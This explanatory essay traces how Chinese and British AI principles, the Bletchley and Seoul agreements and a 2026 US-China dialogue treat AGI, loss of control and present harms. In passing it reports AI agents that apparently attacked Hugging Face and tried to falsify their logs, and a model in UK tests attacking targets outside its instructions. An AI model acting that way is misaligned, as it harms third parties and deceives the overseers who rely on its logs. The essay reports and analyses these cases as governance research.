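On 25 May 2019, three days after ministers adopted the OECD principles, a research academy in Beijing released 15 principles, the last of which mentions both AGI and superintelligence. Three weeks later, China's central government issued its own principles, which kept much of the idea in that last principle but used neither term.

### Who issued the principles

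The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, led the drafting of the principles. BAAI's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* lists Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance among those that endorsed it on the day of its release. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) also lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

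Most of the bodies behind the principles depend on the state, although the principles are not a government document. Their endorsement suggests that officials did not strongly object to the text, but it did not commit any ministry to act on it. BAAI called the principles an "initiative" and attached no reporting requirements, inspections or penalties.

Zeng also told China Daily that the principles reflected "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society".

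Seven of the principles cover research and development. Under these, developers should serve humanity, make systems more controllable and share AI platforms so that nobody monopolises them. Three cover use, including informed consent and a way to withdraw data or a service when something unexpected happens. The other five cover governance: jobs, cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", revising rules as the technology changes, more detailed guidelines for particular fields, and "Long-term Planning".

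### The clause on long-term planning

The two-sentence "Long-term Planning" principle recommends encouraging continuous research on the potential risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. It also recommends considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature.

The Beijing AI Principles do not define augmented intelligence, AGI or superintelligence. The usual Chinese term for augmented intelligence is 增强智能, literally "enhanced intelligence", and superintelligence is 超级智能. AGI is usually 通用人工智能, which can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese official who uses it may be thinking of today's large language models. Some researchers prefer 强人工智能, "strong AI".

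*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, suggests what the 2019 drafters had in mind. It defines AGI in much the usual way, and superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in every cognitive function. It groups people empowered by augmented intelligence with human intelligence, not with machines. If the 2019 drafters used "augmented intelligence" in the same way, their clause also covers people who use technology to extend their own minds. The risks of doing so are quite different from those of a machine that escapes control, and the clause does not specify how to divide research between them.

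The verbs "encouraged" and "considered" are weak. A science agency that mentioned AGI safety in one call for proposals each year would arguably have encouraged continuous research, even if nobody applied. An agency that considered a strategic design and rejected it as too expensive would have complied with the second sentence. The clause also doesn't assign responsibility to anyone. It could apply to ministries, universities, companies or all of them, and each could reasonably expect another to pay.

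Still, the clause has one advantage over OpenAI's promise to help a rival that is close to AGI, because nobody has to forecast AGI before starting the research. The EU's experts had dropped a similar request for research from their guidelines the month before.

The aim is much more ambitious than the means. To "ensure" that AI is "always" beneficial would require something like a solution to alignment that survives every later improvement. Including nature also adds a difficulty that the Asilomar principles mostly avoid by emphasizing humanity. A very capable system might protect a river by shutting the factories that a town depends on. Another Beijing principle requires AI research and development to serve humanity and conform to human values, which probably rules out the worst such outcomes, but the Beijing AI Principles do not explain how to weigh humanity against nature.

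### Zeng's reasons

Zeng's reported remarks at the launch concerned global cooperation and what he called "optimal symbiosis", and did not explain why the principles covered AGI. His later statements better show his thinking. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. In February 2026 he discussed superintelligence with a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. China Daily published excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the motto "better slow than sorry", and introduced them as an account of why safety should be the top priority.

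These remarks fit the clause, but both came after ChatGPT had changed the debate, so they are weak evidence of his motives in 2019. The word "symbiosis" may be better evidence, because it appears in both the 2019 principles and the title of the 2023 text. The 2023 text claims that AGI and superintelligence, unlike present machines, "have life". Someone who expects to share the world with living machines has a reason to plan early even if they don't fear extinction. The claim is contentious, but people can worry about losing control of AI without accepting it.

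### What the national texts kept

The Chinese government's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) followed on 17 June. An expert committee under the science ministry wrote its eight principles, which are also soft law. The last, on "agile governance", calls for continued research into the potential risks of more advanced future AI, so that AI always develops in a way that benefits society. It does not name AGI or superintelligence.

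The national committee's clause is close to the Beijing one, perhaps because Zeng belonged to the committee. It does not mention nature or augmented intelligence. It is also slightly firmer, because it calls for research, while the Beijing AI Principles asked only that research be encouraged. "More advanced AI" is vaguer than AGI but may be more practical. Next year's model is more advanced than this year's, so officials can study its risks without first agreeing that it is a step towards AGI. But they could also satisfy the principle by studying only next year's model.

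The same committee published ethical norms in September 2021. These do not mention AGI either, and they omit the 2019 sentence about more advanced systems. They do say that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under human control. These provisions would apply to an AGI, as would the OECD's 2024 clause on overriding and decommissioning systems. But the norms treat stopping a system as a human right, which would be of little use if the system resisted.

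### A real concern, or a clause without much effect

One reading of the Beijing clause is that leading Chinese researchers were worried about AGI. There is good evidence that some were. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, proposed technical defences against the dangers of AGI in an engineering journal. Their co-authors included Huang Tiejun, then head of BAAI, and Gao Wen, one of China's best-known computer scientists. They traced the danger to three sources:

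- models that people cannot interpret;
- algorithms and hardware that are unreliable;
- autonomous consciousness that people cannot control.

They proposed assessing an AGI's capabilities, motives and behaviour. Judging motives separately is sensible, since good behaviour in tests may not last. They also wanted more international cooperation and strict limits on an AGI's basic values. Their third source of danger is the most doubtful, for the same reason as the claim about living machines, but the rest of their agenda overlaps a good deal with the IEEE committee's 2016 recommendations.

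Senior researchers have continued to address the subject. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the group held its fifth meeting in London in April 2026 and warned that groups with little technical ability might acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. At Fudan University, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote about the risks and ethics of an age of superintelligence in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*.

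This shows lasting concern among a group of prominent people, but not how many Chinese researchers share it. The institutions that endorsed the Beijing principles accepted all 15 as a package, so some may have paid little attention to the last one.

On the other reading, the clause had little influence on state policy, which treats advanced AI mainly as something to build. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argued that AGI is now part of China's plan for modernisation. It pointed to a ministry meeting in June 2025 and the "AI+" action plan that August, which tied frontier models to industrial upgrading and to milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

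That case has two weaknesses. First, the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous, so a plan to develop it may be a plan for better general-purpose models. The AI+ plan's main numerical targets are for how widely people use AI devices and agents, not for matching human intelligence. Second, the Beijing clause did not call for restraint in developing AGI. A government could develop AGI as fast as possible and still satisfy the clause by generously funding research on its risks.

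Later state documents also suggest that the concern persisted. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (*全球人工智能治理倡议*, Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) repeats the 2019 aim in slightly different words, that AI should always develop in a direction that benefits human civilisation. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI's risks as "unprecedented" and calls for the technology to be safe and controllable. These phrases are broad, and the Chinese word in both texts, 安全, means security as well as safety, so an official could read them as a call to keep AI secure from hackers.

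China's cybersecurity authorities published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It listed the possibility of AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It described loss of control as a threat to human survival and development, a danger few governments have stated so plainly in an official text.

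On this evidence, the second reading is too strong as a description of China's 2025 policy but is probably right about the clause's effect. The framework's drafters were responding to much more capable models than those of 2019 and to an international debate about them, and nothing in the record traces their wording to BAAI. The framework is also guidance, not law. A better test of the 2019 commitment would be how much China has spent on research into long-term risks, but neither the Beijing clause nor the national principle set a budget.

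### The dialogue with the United States

The US and Chinese governments held a first dialogue on AI at trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two sides announced a permanent arrangement. In the official texts quoted by ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and expected the exchange "in November 2026". Both announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

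Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the foreign ministry in Beijing was more careful, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". Washington uses the term for AI in general, as in the White House Accord signed a few days later. The confusion carries over into Chinese. When ifeng reported the American plans for the talks in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), it translated the term as 超级智能, which researchers use for machines far beyond human ability.

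The agenda does include a concern from the older literature, loss of control. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to do so.

If AI agents from an American laboratory accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and could not tell whether it was an attack. Washington could use the channel to explain, but only if the laboratory had noticed the intrusion and told the government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country first needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents.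 OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack shows that companies can be slow to notice their own involvement. The attack took place on 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Beijing would also have to believe the explanation, since a government behind a deliberate attack could call the attack an accident too. Computer logs might help prove the claim, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to falsify their logs.

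Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check it. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems.

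No public report appears to confirm that the separate exchange due in November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the dialogue's next steps, still gave November as the date. The delegations may have met quietly, since the dialogue is part of the regular trade talks. American officials could also count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, because Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue.

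## The United Kingdom's statements, 2016 to 2023

On 12 October 2016, the day the White House released its report, a committee of British MPs published its own. Over the next seven years, the United Kingdom went from wondering whether general AI was possible to hosting a summit where 28 countries and the EU warned of "catastrophic" harm from AI. The first two of the country's main texts came from parliamentary committees, which can only recommend action. The government must reply to them but need not agree. The government wrote the third text and negotiated the fourth.

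### The Commons report of 2016

In *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee described general AI as similar to human intelligence and noted that nobody had built it. Experts disagreed about when it might arrive and whether it was possible. The committee took no side, but it quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever".

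The committee had heard from people who worried about such machines, including Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, who gave evidence in person. His institute and three similar organisations proposed a "Warnock-style" commission. Mary Warnock's inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research reported in 1984 and led to a law and a regulator six years later.

The MPs thought it "too soon" for regulations covering the whole sector, but wanted careful scrutiny to begin immediately. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The commission would write principles and advise ministers on any regulation needed to limit AI's "progression". The term is vague, but the commission's work could have included considering whether to restrain AI's development, a role the White House had not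 proposed for any public body.

The government replied in January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016), and never set up the commission. Later that year it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which worked mainly on how organisations use data and existing AI.

### The Lords report of 2018

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was more dismissive. *AI in the UK* (2018) defined AGI as a machine that has, or can convincingly simulate, "all of the intellectual capacities of a human being", and might surpass them. The report used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems unless it stated otherwise. The committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed AI's real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

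The committee's main reason was that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI. It cited one piece of written evidence for this, from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Two other witnesses, John Naughton and Toby Walsh, thought that alarming portrayals of AI drew attention to remote threats such as superintelligence and away from immediate problems. The committee was also cautious because of AI's history. It recounted how enthusiasm for AI had twice collapsed, and how the Lighthill report of 1973 had doubted that anyone would build general-purpose AI in the twentieth century.

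The claim about progress was a fair summary of mainstream opinion in 2018, but it depended on people being able to tell progress towards AGI from progress in narrow AI. The committee counted language translation as narrow. Only a year earlier, Google researchers had designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, and tested it mainly on translation. Work that looked narrow in 2018 therefore led to the systems that later made governments take AGI seriously.

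Researchers on extinction risks at first put little pressure on the Lords committee. Beard (2017), writing in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* for a group that included CSER researchers, began with AI's benefits and how widely people would share them. After the committee published its report, The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) complained more strongly that the committee had passed over superintelligence, and invoked Hawking. Hawking's fame does not settle the matter, but the committee had given little argument for leaving the subject out.

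The committee decided that regulation specific to AI was not yet appropriate and proposed five principles. One of them, quoted in Rutland's *UK can 'lead way on ethical AI'*, was that people should never give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive" others. This principle would apply to an AGI but, like UNESCO's later provisions, covers only power that people choose to hand over. The committee also recommended that the government convene a global summit on norms for AI. The summit took place five years later and dealt largely with the kind of risk the committee had played down.

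### The National AI Strategy of 2021

In September 2021 the UK Government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan mostly about skills, investment and growth. Near the end, the government states that it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes such a system would bring. No earlier British government text had made a comparable statement.

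An earlier passage gives the reasons. Ministers wrote that AGI might sound like science fiction, but that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". They called it critical to watch how the technology developed and to steer it in a peaceful, "human-aligned" direction. They were also cautious about the idea, pointing out that since the 1950s people had been predicting AI's great breakthroughs in "about 20 years". Their first concern was the effect of existing systems, and they expected AI to disrupt society long before any system "wakes up". That phrase confuses capability with consciousness, as the US Chamber of Commerce had done in 2016.

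The government promised to:

- set up medium- and long-term "horizon scanning" for AI safety within six months;
- have its Office for AI coordinate an accurate assessment of long-term safety and risks across departments;
- monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly;
- work with national security officials, the armed forces and leading researchers on catastrophic risks.

These promises identify who is responsible for keeping them, which most early statements failed to do. But only the first had a firm deadline, and none came with a budget or a promise to publish the results. By comparison, the government listed more than £2.3 billion of public investment in AI since 2014, including £250 million for a health laboratory and another £250 million for self-driving vehicles. It also described the goal of the last promise inconsistently. In the summary of actions it wanted to learn how to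 "mitigate" catastrophic risks, but in the chapter on governance it wanted to learn how to "prevent" them.

### What the 2021 sentence changed

For eighteen months the strategy changed little that the public could see. The government appears not to have published the long-term risk assessment. In July 2022 it set out its approach to regulation, which asked regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical" ones. Most people in 2022 would have called non-aligned AGI hypothetical, so this guidance conflicted with the strategy.

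The strategy had promised a white paper on regulation for early 2022. The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, came out in March 2023 and proposed a central team to monitor risks across the economy. Ministers gave existential risk from AGI as an example of a low-probability, high-impact risk the team should consider. This is probably the clearest follow-up to the 2021 promises. However, the white paper proposed no new law for the team to enforce and left regulation to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance.

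In April 2023, the government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. At first ministers stressed building British capability in large models and getting public services to use them, but the taskforce concentrated on safety under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned publicly about a race to "God-like AI". The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and it became the AI Safety Institute in November.

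There is little reason to credit the 2021 sentence with any of this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That month the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These events explain the timing much better than a line in a strategy from two years earlier. The sentence may have made it easier for officials to raise the subject, but the government set up the institution and funded it only after the technology had impressed ministers directly.

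### Bletchley: from AGI to frontier AI

Sunak invited governments, companies and researchers to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries present, including the United States, China and India, agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The declaration is about "frontier AI", by which it mainly means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". It does not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction.

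The term "frontier AI" had recently entered policy debates. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had used it for models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. The Bletchley Declaration's definition left out danger and kept the comparison with existing models, so a government could agree that a model was at the frontier without conceding that it was dangerous.

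This change of vocabulary made it less important to settle the old disagreement about whether and when superintelligence would arrive. Suppose evaluators give a model 40 tasks in which it must break into a simulated computer network. Last year's best model completed 6 of them, and this year's completes 22. An official who expects superintelligence by 2030 and one who thinks it impossible would both have reason to worry about the country's power grid. Neither would have to judge how close the model is to human intelligence, a judgement that the White House's 2016 milestones had required.

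The wording on harm also left room for different beliefs. According to the Declaration, there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but "potential" doesn't specify how likely that harm is. A government worried about terrorists could take this to mean a biological weapon made with a model's help, while one worried about loss of control could take it to mean a system that escapes its operators. The signatories named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU's lawmakers later used the same phrase in the AI Act's recital on systemic risk.

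The change of vocabulary can obscure the limits of testing. A test can show that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right way to ask. Loss of control is even harder to test for, since a capable model might hide the signs. The word "today's" in the definition of frontier AI is also ambiguous. If it means November 2023, most new general-purpose models by 2026 are frontier AI, including cheap ones. If it means the present, whenever that is, a model stops being frontier AI when better ones overtake it, even though it keeps any dangerous capabilities it had.

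The Declaration gives developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encourages them to be open about their plans. It names no event that would bring a firm duty into force, and it assigns nobody to check what developers do. The signatories did agree to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

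On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, reached a firmer agreement with leading companies. They backed government testing of new models before and after release, but this still depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the British institute access to models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic did so later that year.

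### Present harms and the government's reply

More than 100 trade unions, charities and experts wrote to Sunak just before the summit, calling it a missed opportunity. They argued that the communities and workers most affected by AI had been shut out, while big technology companies had a large say. They gave the examples of people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan. In London on the summit's first day, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, similarly asked whether it was not "existential" for an older man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

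The government had explained the summit's focus in September, in its introductory document. The summit would concentrate on misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it, where less work was under way. The government said it did not want to minimise misinformation, discrimination or job losses, but thought existing international bodies and national policies were best placed to deal with them. Officials also added a session on risks to society, covering elections, bias and inequality, and the Declaration mentions fairness, privacy and human rights.

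Dividing the work this way was reasonable for a two-day meeting, since the OECD and UNESCO already had principles on those subjects. The reply's reference to national policies was weak, because the UK's own white paper offered no new legal protection to someone dismissed by an algorithm. The complaint about who attended is also still valid, since unions could have contributed to a discussion of advanced systems that might replace their members.

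### What companies promised in Seoul

The next summit, held online and in Seoul in May 2024, produced the closest thing to a rule. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, as well as Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to take the following steps:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release.
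2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them.
3. Explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds.
4. State what it would do if a model reached one and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Publish a framework covering all this before the Paris summit of February 2025.

This commitment specifies when it applies, who is responsible and what follows, and it does not depend on anyone recognising AGI. But each company sets its own threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The commitments are not legally binding, and they suggest that companies take advice on thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate".

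Compliance has been uneven. In its 2025 review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks. Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu were among those it did not list. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished its framework in August 2025.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises because Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March and published the model's safety information weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The dispute was hard to settle because the commitments call for public transparency but set no deadline for it.

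The fourth step is under more strain. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which leaves it free in some circumstances to continue without the safeguards it once required. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Both companies can argue that they still have the thresholds and processes required by the Seoul commitments. But most people would not call a risk "intolerable" if a company could loosen its limit once a competitor had crossed it.

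The Seoul commitments have been more successful as a model for legislation. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to produce similar documents. The UK, which organised the commitments with South Korea, has not put them into law.

### The British position in 2026

The government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A minister told peers in the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI* (2026) that the institute had tested more than 30 models by January 2026. Its work shows how far people can now measure loss of control. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the institute gave an early version of OpenAI's model tasks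 in a simulation. The model completed an attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so these figures do not describe how the model would behave for ordinary users.

The institute cannot stop a release. It published those results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out the model. It also relies on companies for access. lovkush's *A pause on superintelligent AI* reproduces a debate in which a peer asked ministers to consult on giving the institute a statutory basis and compelling companies to open their models for testing. Compulsion would end the institute's dependence on goodwill, but companies might then share only what the law required. American developers might also release some models late in Britain, or not at all.

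Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim of legislating. In January 2026 Baroness Ritchie reminded the House of Lords (2026) of a promise to consult and legislate on AGI and superintelligence. A week later the minister would not "speculate on any further legislation". The government also told the House of Lords that existing regulators would oversee AI, informed by the institute's findings. This works for uses of AI that already have a regulator, such as medical devices, but leaves a gap where the danger arises while a company is training a model, before anyone uses it.

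Parliament has become more worried since 2018, although opinions differ widely. A Lords committee reported in 2024 that existential risk had a "non-zero likelihood" but was not likely within three years, as a speaker recalled in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*. Lord Fairfax, opening a debate in the House of Lords (2026), feared there might be only five years left to protect humanity from superintelligence. Lord Ranger told the House of Lords (2026) in February that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and urged more help for small AI firms. The House of Lords Library pointed peers to a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might "evade human oversight and control".

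The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had taken evidence on superintelligence from Roman Yampolskiy, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. In 2016, MPs judged it too soon to regulate the whole sector and asked for a commission to keep the question under review.

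## Whether concern with long-term risk crowds out present harms

The unions and charities that criticised the Bletchley summit in 2023 repeated a complaint that was already several years old. In 2016 the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as racist and sexist algorithms. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, quoted her as typical of one side in a dispute among AI experts. The other side replies that if advanced AI could kill everyone, people have to prepare before anyone can prove the danger is real.

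### The distraction argument

Crawford's complaint, as later critics developed it, rests on four claims:

1. Money, expertise and political attention for dealing with AI are limited.
2. Warnings about extinction direct some of them to harms that may never happen.
3. People whom AI systems harm now therefore get less help.
4. This suits developers, because a distant danger does not threaten this year's profits.

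Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) made the most developed recent version of this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, published in September 2025 by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated decisions affect people. They accepted that powerful AI carries long-term risks but objected to longtermism, which they defined as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate decisions. A longtermist who multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people gets a figure that no present harm can match. Loi and colleagues concluded that the two outlooks will stay "structurally at odds" because one of them "is designed to override the other".

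This goes further than the claim that resources are limited, because a longtermist with twice the money would spend the extra in the same way. The calculation also leaves out anything that is hard to count. Someone who believes that no benefit to others can justify violating a person's dignity cannot express that belief as a number, so the result looks neutral but favours one kind of ethics.

Loi and colleagues reasoned that, for developers, superintelligence will either stay under control, which keeps profits safe, or escape, which makes profits irrelevant. A company can therefore fund safety research and look responsible without changing how it treats people today. This argument is less convincing now than it was in 2025, because in 2026 OpenAI paused training and shelved a model over problems with control, and complained of the "real competitive cost" of one pause. However, OpenAI decided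 for itself when to stop, which a company cannot do under a law against discrimination.

The point about longtermism also applies only to people who accept it. Few politicians consider trillions of future people when they vote on a budget, and people can worry about extinction because it would kill those alive today. The argument therefore requires evidence that longtermists have steered public decisions. Loi and colleagues noted that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, ran a fellowship that placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the foundation had access, but not that the Senate neglected anything as a result.

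*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy parties in the global North use the language of existential risk in a way that minimises future suffering while ignoring actual suffering elsewhere. Its example is Kenya, which had misinformation wars before large language models existed.

### Whether the warnings caused the neglect

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the popular version of the distraction argument piece by piece. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. They listed four effects that critics blame on talk of existential risk:

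- more hype and investment;
- technology executives who dominate policy debates and favour self-regulation;
- companies that steer public discussion towards future risks;
- politicians who write laws for future systems.

For each, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes anything away from present harms.

They found other explanations more likely. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT probably caused both the increase and the alarm. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

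These are reasonable doubts about cause, but they rest on a few examples, mostly American and from 2023 and 2024. The Californian example is already out of date, since the state now requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Swoboda and colleagues also conceded that some trade-offs are real. For example, a team might spend a month removing biased and abusive text from a model's training data, which someone worried about extinction could consider a waste of time. Their paper, which came out eight months before AlgorithmWatch's, does not address the claim that longtermists' own method stops them from giving present harms equal weight.

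### The neglect argument

People who want more attention for long-term risk also start from limited time and resources. They argue as follows:

1. Advanced AI could do irreversible harm, up to human extinction.
2. Preventing that harm would take years of research, training and law-making.
3. Clear proof of the danger may come when less time than that remains.
4. So people should start preparing before they have proof.

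If preparation takes eight years and unmistakable signs appear three years before the danger, a government that waits for those signs will finish preparing five years too late.

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the Cambridge philosopher Price gave a strong defence of the last step. Price proposed that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who wants to set the danger aside. Criminal courts similarly put the burden on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person does such serious harm.

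Price suggested commercial aviation as a rough guide to how low the risk should be. Assuming about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, he arrived at roughly one accident per 10 million flights, and treated that as an upper limit on the risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. At that limit, the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people now alive would still be 800. AlgorithmWatch's main objection to longtermism does not apply to this calculation, because it leaves out future generations.

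Price criticised a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He called this little short of reckless, because *Nature* could not have had enough expert support to dismiss the danger. He was right about that, but the editors could accept that the danger is real and still think present harms get too little attention.

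Some critics distrust the probabilities. Loi and colleagues wrote that such calculations ideally use frequencies observed in repeated trials, like coin flips, while probabilities for AGI are personal judgements about something unprecedented. Price had already considered a similar objection, pointing out that risk management often has to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements. He gave the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. The thousandfold gap supports AlgorithmWatch's warning that expert numbers can be badly wrong. But NASA still had to decide whether to launch, and engineers had correctly warned about the seals that failed.

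Others think waiting is safe because people will have many chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested in 2016 that people would notice such a machine and turn it off, although he later came to see AI as an existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues answered that people can't rely on intervening once a superintelligence exists, because it would by definition plan and persuade better than they do. The more reliable chances come earlier, which is a reason to prepare. OpenAI took more than a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which also counts against Schmidt's suggestion that people would notice.

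The largest gap in Price's case is how much to spend. His rule covers when people may ignore a danger, but not whether a ministry with €10 million should spend €1 million or €9 million on it. Both arguments can be right, because a country could spend too little on long-term risk and still take what it does spend from people who need help now.

### Proposals to reconcile the two sides

Baum called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists", and wanted to replace the division with a different one. On one side would be everyone who wants AI to benefit society, and on the other those who develop it for its intellectual interest. He proposed three joint projects:

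- making concern for society normal among AI researchers;
- technical research that helps at any level of capability, such as the work on flawed reward functions by Amodei and colleagues;
- policy that gives governments expertise in AI.

He advised putting near-term AI first in practice because researchers and officials care more about it, and he expected their concern for society to last as systems became more capable. The two groups could do plenty together under this approach, but it doesn't include a way to divide a budget between them.

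Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that people wrongly see near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. Early choices about a technology, for example, can restrict later ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that the social and political harms of existing AI can worsen other existential risks. AlgorithmWatch gave an example in which human-rights violations erode democracy, and weakened democracies then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone.

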